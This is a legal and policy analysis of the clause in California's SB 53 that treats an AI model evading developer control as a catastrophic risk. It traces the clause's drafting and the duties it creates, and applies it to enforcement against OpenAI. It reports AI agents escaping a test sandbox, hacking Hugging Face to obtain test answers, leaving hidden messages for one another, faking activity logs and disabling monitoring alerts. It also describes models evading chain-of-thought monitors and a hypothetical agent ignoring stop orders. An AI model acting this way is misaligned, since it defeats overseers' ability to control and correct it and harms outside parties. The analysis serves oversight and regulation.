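# Evading developer control as a catastrophic risk in state AI law

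## What the clause says and how it was written

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, regulates the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of such models. Most of the act concerns disclosure. Developers have to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk" and report some kinds of serious incident to the state. The act defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model does, and one item on its list is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (the control clause). This clause reflects an old concern of AI safety research, loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the direction of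 the people responsible for it. The clause is narrower than that concern because it covers evading control only if this could lead to mass death, mass injury or more than a billion dollars of damage.

The act covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts training one intending to exceed the threshold, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have heavier duties, but the definition of catastrophic risk is the same for all developers.

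### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco's second attempt. His earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed both houses in August 2024. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

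Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September of that year, reprints much of his veto message. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role. But he objected that SB 1047 picked out models by size and cost and ignored where people used them, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted any such law to rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

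To gather that evidence he set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill, as Senator Scott Wiener's office acknowledged, but it recommended transparency, incident reporting and a way of choosing which risks to regulate. It advised policymakers to consider "marginal risk", meaning whether these models create dangers beyond those that society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines.

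Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around those recommendations. The final version has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, and the bill became law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The chain of conditions

The definition of catastrophic risk is a single long sentence, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces from the state code. It works as a chain, and a risk falls outside the definition if any link fails:

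1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only cause.
3. The harm is large: more than 50 people die or are seriously hurt, or the damaged and lost property adds up to over $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons route). Or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (the crime route). Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

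Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets the threshold. The grammar leaves it slightly unclear whether the single-incident requirement applies to the casualties or only to the property damage. The Assembly committee read it as applying to both, which seems right.

The act then excludes three things from the definition. The first is risk from information that a model outputs when much the same information is publicly available elsewhere, which bears on the weapons route and hardly at all on control. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. This matters more for control, because if a model evaded its operators' control during a lawful military operation, the resulting deaths might not count. The third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software without materially contributing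 to it. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) always run in combination with other software, so developers may well invoke this exclusion, but it adds little because the definition already requires material contribution. The Assembly committee also noted that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property, so a collapse in a developer's share price after an escape would not by itself be a billion-dollar loss under the act.

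So evasion by itself is not a catastrophic risk. A model that copies itself to an outside server and stays idle there has, on any ordinary understanding, evaded its developer's control, yet it has injured nobody and destroyed nothing. But the definition concerns *risk*, and an escape that did no damage can still be good evidence that the next one will. Whether the risk is catastrophic under the act depends on whether the developer could foresee that the idle copy might go on to cause a disaster, and the developer is the first to make that judgment.

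Some published summaries leave out the harm that the act requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a list in which "loss of control" stands beside weapons attacks and autonomous crime, with no threshold of harm. The omission makes the act look stronger than it is, which is odd for an advocacy group that was arguing that the act is too weak. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* makes a related mistake about the incidents that developers must report. It lists loss of control among them but omits the condition that somebody be killed or injured. A press release from Wiener's own office makes the same omission. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* and Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* both correctly include the thresholds.

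### How the wording changed

SB 1047 had no clause on evading developer control. Its definition of "critical harm" covered weapons with mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, and "other grave harms" of comparable severity. A disaster that resulted from a model's escape would have counted only if it fit one of these categories, most likely the last. The list of "hazardous capabilities" in an early draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized, did not include evading control either. Yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems" when it explained the bill's purpose.

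The nearest equivalent in SB 1047 was its definition of a safety incident. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", the escape of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the critical failure of technical controls. Each counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The bill dealt with control mainly through what developers had to build and report, and did not include evading control in its list of harms.

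The control clause first appeared in SB 53, before the working group published its final report. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analyzes the text of 27 March, lists a model "evading the control of its developer or user" as one of four routes to what the bill then called "critical risk". At that stage the bill only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster, so the phrase helped define what an employee could safely report. It later came to define what companies must assess and publish.

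By July 2025 the bill included transparency duties, and Wiener had moved the phrase to a separate list of "dangerous capabilities". The Assembly committee's analysis from that month, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, describes one of these as the capacity to "evade the control of its large developer or user". Catastrophic risk then meant a risk of mass harm from an incident involving one of those capabilities. The amendments of 5 September moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk.

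| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the concept | Critical harm | Critical risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", no number | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
| Crimes by a model | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
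| Human involvement in those crimes | Limited | Limited | Limited | None that is meaningful |
| Evading control | Not listed | Listed | Listed as a capability | Listed as conduct |

The September changes widened the definition by halving the casualty figure and narrowed it with two smaller edits. The Assembly committee's list of narrowing amendments omits the casualty change. In July the harm could come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct"; the enacted text keeps only the single incident. For evasion, this may matter more than the casualty figure. A model loose on the internet might do its damage through thousands of small thefts over several months, and a lawyer could argue that no single incident met the threshold. The other edit replaced a model's capacity to evade control with actual evasion. The effect is probably modest, since the definition still covers risks as well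 as events, but a developer now has to consider an incident in which the evasion takes place.

The Assembly committee's stated reason for the list fits evasion badly. The committee wrote that each listed item was a capability that would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. That fairly describes making a pathogen or writing malware, but evading a developer's control never required human expertise, because no earlier software was capable of it. The committee's next point is a better reason for including evasion. It wrote that these models can act with little or no human prompting, and so can "evade control in ways that previous technologies could not". On that reasoning, evasion passes the working group's test of marginal risk rather easily, because existing tools such as search engines never posed this risk.

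In July the committee wanted a related provision that would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. This was weaker than SB 1047, which would have required them to have that ability. The provision was dropped, and the enacted law does not mention shutdown in the list of topics that a developer's published framework must cover or in the list for its reports on new models.

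### Undefined words

The act does not define "evading", "control" or "user", and its wording varies. In the full text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, "loss of control" appears in the legislature's findings and in the definition of a reportable incident. Elsewhere the act refers to a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" and to one that uses deception to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. Lawyers usually presume that different words in a statute mean different things, and the presumption makes some sense here. "Evading" implies that the model acts, but a developer can lose control of a model without the model doing anything, for instance when a thief copies the weights.

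It is harder to say whether "evading" also implies a purpose. Suppose a model keeps running because an engineer wired the off switch badly. If evasion requires something like an aim of escaping, this is only a malfunction, and anyone applying the clause will have to establish facts about the internal workings of a neural network. If it doesn't, the broken switch counts as evasion. The findings put loss of control in the same sentence as "malfunctions", which slightly favors the broader reading. A court could also look at the behavior that the Assembly committee had in mind when it wrote about models evading human oversight, but not all of its examples clearly involve evading a developer. One model, facing replacement, copied its own code to the machine meant for its successor. GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a visual impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep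 bots out. Other models cheated at chess by hacking their opponent. The self-copying is evasion of a developer on any view, but the chess models broke rules, and it is not obvious whose control they evaded.

The "or" in "developer or user" can be read two ways, and the readings give different results when the developer and the user want different things. On the first reading, it is enough for the model to escape the control of either one. A user who talks a model out of its safety restrictions has then caused it to evade the developer's control, even though the model is doing exactly what the user asks. This reading also has the odd result that a model that follows its developer's rules and refuses a user's order has evaded the user's control. On the second reading, the model must escape both, so that nobody responsible is directing it. This is closer to what people usually mean by loss of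 control, but it excludes a model that disobeys its developer to serve a malicious customer. "User" is also unclear, because it could mean the person typing or a business that builds a product on the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee paraphrased the phrase as "developers or deployers", which suggests the business.

Critics of the bill complained that it was vague, mostly because of how it might affect employment disputes. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published while the bill was pending, argued that standards such as "loss of control" and "no meaningful human oversight" were so loose that an employee facing dismissal could easily obtain an injunction by invoking them. Business groups objected that the whistleblower test, which depends on danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", was inherently subjective.

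These open questions matter less for developers than their number suggests. Most of the puzzling cases never reach the thresholds of harm. A model that refuses a user's order, for example, has not put 51 people in danger. Each large developer also writes its own account of how it assesses these risks, so it can choose a working meaning of "control". The ambiguity is a bigger problem for employees and the officials who hear from them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* pointed out that when an insider reports that a model has evaded its developer's control, the state office that takes the report has to understand what the claim means and find out whether it is true. The statute gives that office little guidance and sets up no routine for improving the wording. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer"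 and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

### What the clause adds to the crime route

Another objection is that the clause is redundant. A model that escapes and then causes a disaster will very often have broken into computers, stolen something or killed people, and the crime route already covers cyberattacks, theft and murder.

This objection was strong against the March 2025 text. The crime route then covered every Penal Code offense that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and it is hard to think of a mass-casualty escape that would have involved none of them. The drafters later narrowed that route twice, first to extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies, and then to four named crimes. They also tightened the condition on human involvement, from limited intervention to no meaningful oversight. The wording of the control clause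 barely changed in those months, but more cases came to depend on it as the crime route narrowed. Manslaughter, arson and sabotage are not among the four crimes, so if an autonomous model caused a disaster through one of them, without a cyberattack, only the control clause could bring it within the definition.

In a hypothetical case, a private utility uses an agent built on a frontier model to balance a regional power grid, and gives it valid credentials for the switching equipment. During a heat wave, the agent starts cutting power to whole districts to protect a transformer. The operator on duty orders it to stop. The agent continues because its training rewarded finished tasks and never taught it to put a stop order first. By the time engineers disconnect it by hand, 60 people who depended on air conditioning or powered medical equipment are dead.

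The control clause is easier to apply here than the others because the agent disregarded its user's command. No weapon was involved. The agent used access that the utility gave it, so its conduct is hard to call a cyberattack, although the act does not define that word either. It stole nothing and threatened nobody. Murder generally requires an intent to kill or something close to it, and this agent was protecting a transformer, so the nearest human crime is probably manslaughter. A human was also supervising throughout. One could argue that supervision is not "meaningful" if the agent ignores it, but the utility's lawyers would have a decent reply.

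The other requirements must also be met. Sixty deaths exceed 50, one blackout is one incident, and the deployment of the model plainly contributed. Foreseeability is less certain. The risk was foreseeable if the developer's own tests had shown the model ignoring stop orders, but the developer could argue otherwise if no such behavior had ever appeared. The case also depends on the deaths more than one might expect, because lost sales and lost wages during a blackout are not obviously "damage to, or loss of, property".

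Small changes to the story would take it outside the cases that only this clause covers. If the agent had changed the operator's password to block the stop order, its conduct would look much more like a cyberattack, and the crime route might cover it. If the engineers had shut the agent down after ten minutes, with nobody hurt, it would have evaded control just as completely. But the state could then call it a catastrophic risk only based on what might foreseeably happen the next time.

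## What developers must do because of the clause

The definition of catastrophic risk imposes no duty by itself. It matters because other parts of SB 53 use the term, and each of those parts covers a model that evades control if mass harm could foreseeably follow. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the main duties are these:

| Duty | Who owes it | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
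| Summarize risk assessments in a public report on each new model | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers; no penalty in the act for others |
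| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | The employee can sue |

Only the Attorney General can seek the penalties, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The act does not define a single violation, so it is unclear whether a company that omits the same assessment for three models has broken the law once or three times.

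### From the definition to the duties

A frontier AI framework must cover ten topics, of which capability thresholds and mitigations are the important ones for control. The developer must define the level of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and describe how it tests for that level and what safeguards follow. It must also describe how it reviews these before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the threshold requirement by amendment, drawing on the working group's report.

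Thresholds work better for weapons risks than for the risk that a model evades its developer's control. A developer can ask whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, and biologists can check the answer. To set a threshold for evading control, the developer has to decide how much skill at deception or independent action is too much, which depends partly on how good its own monitoring is.

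Another of the ten topics is catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A model can escape before it goes on sale, and the July 2026 break-in began during internal testing. Circumventing oversight is also a lower threshold than evading control. A model that switches off a logging tool but continues its assigned work has arguably circumvented oversight without evading control, although the framework has to address this only as a source of catastrophic risk.

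When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put these in a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a release. It may redact trade secrets and security details. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

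Developers send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. They submit the summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The act exempts the summaries from public records requests. It requires OES to review developers' incident reports but does not expressly require it to read the summaries or act on them, even if one warns that a model repeatedly evades its monitors.

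The ban on false statements also applies outside the required documents. It would cover a blog post or an interview in which a company misdescribed how it manages the risk of a model escaping, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has violated the act. The first ground raises all the difficulties of defining catastrophic risk, and the second is much easier to use. An engineer with good reason to believe that the company skipped a loss-of-control assessment promised in its framework can report that alone, without showing that more than 50 people are in danger. Large developers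 must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

### What the act leaves to developers

SB 53 sets no standard for how well a developer must control its models, and it omits SB 1047's requirements for shutdown and outside audits. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but a company that used none could apparently say so and comply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could also have led to developers being required to take further measures against loss-of-control incidents.

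Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI also wanted SB 53 to go beyond reporting. The company later supported state bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

SB 53 does not explicitly require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already on the market. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this omission, but it also concedes that the act holds developers to their own commitments, which weakens the objection. A developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, so a promise to reduce risk becomes a legal obligation once the company includes it in the framework.

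The strength of that obligation depends on what the developer has promised. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. If OpenAI concluded that a new model might escape with catastrophic results and released it unchanged, the Attorney General would have a good case. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and its commitment is weaker in the situation the group had in mind, where the model is already on the market. In that situation, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and does not mention withdrawing the model.

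A developer can also change its promises, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, which may be after the change takes effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recently warned that many developers were quietly walking back commitments, KQED reported.

The act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company that announced it does essentially nothing would hardly meet that definition, though Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests it could comply that way. A thin set of protocols probably would qualify. So the law does require developers to reduce the risk, but only as far as they have committed to in their current framework, which they can revise.

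### How OpenAI and Microsoft treat loss of control

OpenAI's framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This category includes both a model evading its developer's or user's controls and autonomous conduct that amounts to one of SB 53's four crimes, so it combines the control clause with most of the crime route. The framework refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries, a difference that may be an oversight.

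For loss of control the framework has three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The model completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations.
- **Tier 2:** The model roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
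- **Tier 3:** The model beats the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

These tiers combine competence and concealment, so it is not obvious where to place a highly capable but transparent model, or a mediocre one that is good at deception. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has separate capability thresholds for advanced autonomy and for loss of control. This seems the better design because a company would want different safeguards for each.

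OpenAI attaches no numbers to its loss-of-control tiers and ties no particular safeguard to any one of them. It calls the tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement, and promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and both complaints concern safeguards or assessments for models that might escape control.

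The first dispute came in February 2026, before the current framework existed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. Under OpenAI's older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, a high rating called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without them.

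OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and that the policy required the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, though it admitted it had no definitive test. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Calvin read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

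OpenAI published its narrower reading in the safety report released with the model. This is awkward because if a company can clarify a safety rule in the document that announces a release, it can avoid the act's procedure for changing a framework, which requires a published justification. Still, OpenAI disclosed its reading, and outsiders could dispute it within days.

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations by OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project pointed out has no assessment for loss of control. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said of developers that it was "totally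 up to them to choose what the rules are" in their frameworks, as long as they then followed those rules.

OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements.

OpenAI's framework is weaker than the commitment Forlini described, which was to give every model a tier in all four categories. Harmful manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI never expressly promises to publish a tier for each model. It does say that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, and that it documents its assessment results in the model reports that SB 53 requires. If OpenAI reviewed the loss-of-control tiers for Astra, it should have published a summary of the result. If it didn't review them, it is hard to see how it followed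 its framework. Its best defense is that the Preparedness evaluations assessed the same risks under another name.

OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to. The description of Tier 2 includes evading such monitors. The finding does not establish that Astra belongs in that tier, because the evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But a tier is supposed to record the developer's judgment on such evidence, and OpenAI did not give the public that judgment. On this point, the September complaint looks stronger than the February one.

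### Enforcement so far

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. To prepare for this kind of work, the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Hirst and Hossain noted in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. After the July break-in, it opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and served a subpoena while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, as it announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

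Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance provisions, both much older than SB 53. But one allegation, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", is close to SB 53's central duty. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson, who replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

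The older laws carry smaller fines but offer broader remedies. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But he is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, pay restitution and give up any profits from them. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. A proven breach of SB 53 could also support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because that law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact.

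### California or Brussels

OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names the same four categories of risk as the framework. One of them, harmful manipulation, is not in SB 53's definition, so the list almost certainly came from the code. The framework's section on loss of control therefore cannot be safely credited to the control clause.

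In OpenAI's definition of loss of control, the words about directing, modifying or shutting down a model follow the European code. The words about evading a developer's or user's controls, and the list of four crimes, come from SB 53. Without the clause, OpenAI would probably still have had a section on loss of control, with a slightly different definition.

The clause has more effect on enforcement. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, which the law defines as protocols for catastrophic risks. Because evading control is on the list of catastrophic risks, this duty covers a developer's promises about loss of control, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer breaks one. OpenAI's promises about manipulation are in the same document, but a court could well decide that California's law does not cover them.

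## The July 2026 break-in and the reporting threshold

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

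Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself. The California Attorney General's Office says the attack lasted about two and a half days. The office also notes OpenAI's claim that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Nobody was physically injured, and the known financial loss was small.

OpenAI then gave access to outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report came out in late August. According to Mission Local's account of the report, agents inside OpenAI's systems had left secret messages for one another on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

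OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went, or how effectively the company had responded. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in those weeks, but it does not establish whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that it should have, because OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already left the test environment.

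### Three kinds of incident that require harm

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The act defines four kinds of incident (reproduced by CounselStack), three of which require actual harm.

The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents have also gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. Even if those systems held model weights, the access would not qualify without a death or injury.

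The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The control clause affects reporting through this category. The break-in partly fits, since the models plainly evaded their developer's control and also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the definition covers separately. But a risk of mass harm materializes only when mass harm occurs, and Hugging Face's losses were far below a billion dollars.

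The third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. One broken arm would be enough, but property damage does not count. If a runaway model erased a company's databases and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, its developer would not have to report the event under any of these three headings.

The act's whistleblower provisions have their own list of critical safety incidents. In the Labor Code text on FindLaw, unauthorized access to model weights counts if it causes property damage, even without an injury. This difference from the reporting rules looks like a drafting accident. As a result, an employee can qualify for whistleblower protection because their job concerns a kind of incident that the developer need not report.

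### Deception of the developer

The fourth kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these elements to the break-in in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

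They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, because the models bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

The finding about falsified logs removes much of that doubt. Developers use logs to see what an agent has done, so an agent that fakes its log deceives the developer in the ordinary sense and also subverts the developer's monitoring. The phrase "deceptive techniques" describes a method, not a state of mind, so it seems weak for OpenAI to reply that deception requires intent, which is very hard to establish in a model. OpenAI would do better to argue that the agent faked the entries to fool the test's scoring system and not the people supervising it. Whether that is true depends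 on details of the logs.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, and their reading fits the text better. The law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment. KQED's reading would exempt almost anything a model did during a safety test, which is when a developer is most likely to be running a dangerous new model with its safeguards off.

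The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability make the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, and that a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass death or a billion dollars of damage. Their argument is good, but an event can reveal a large risk without causing much harm. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company, and their developer did not notice for days. By August, anyone who had thought such an attack unlikely should have changed their mind.

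But the act gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether one occurred. A company that had long expected its models to behave this way could say the event taught it nothing new. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That supports a claim that OpenAI was careless, but it also makes it harder to argue that the attack revealed an increase in risk.

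A later disclosure raises the same difficulty without the dispute over evaluations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that OpenAI had found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents used deception to do so during ordinary work, the duty to report would depend only on whether the behavior showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

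In July, OpenAI had a respectable case for not reporting the break-in. The findings on the logs weaken that case, and whether OpenAI had to report may still matter legally. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so if the falsified logs supplied the missing element of that definition, the 15 days arguably began the day OpenAI learned of them.

### The state's answer

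Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That is true, but it does not answer the critics, who objected that the law had missed a case in which a developer's own models escaped and attacked another company, which is not a routine cybersecurity incident. A better defense of OES is that the legislature chose the threshold and the office cannot lower it. The reporting section, also on CounselStack, lets OES recognize equivalent federal reporting rules by regulation, but does not let it redefine a critical safety incident.

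A report would have revealed little anyway. It has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The act exempts these reports from public records requests, though OES may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. OpenAI's voluntary public account was more detailed than the law would have required.

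The ruling also affects what the state publishes. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If OES still thinks the break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026, was not a critical safety incident, its first report can leave it out.

### The same facts under the earlier texts

The draft of July 2025 would probably have covered the break-in. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out its four kinds of incident, which were broader than those in the enacted law:

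| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or theft | No harm required | Must result in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm required | Harm required |
| Loss of control | Must cause death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | Must cause death or bodily injury |
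| Deception of the developer | Must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, and must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under the draft, loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Hugging Face had to respond to an attack on its servers, and the agents were seeking test answers that did not belong to them. A lawyer could argue about whether cleanup costs count as damage to a *right* in money, but this is a much smaller obstacle than the enacted law's requirement of an injury. The draft's deception category also had no catastrophic-risk test, so the falsified logs alone would probably have been enough to require a report. OpenAI would have had to send its report to the Attorney General.

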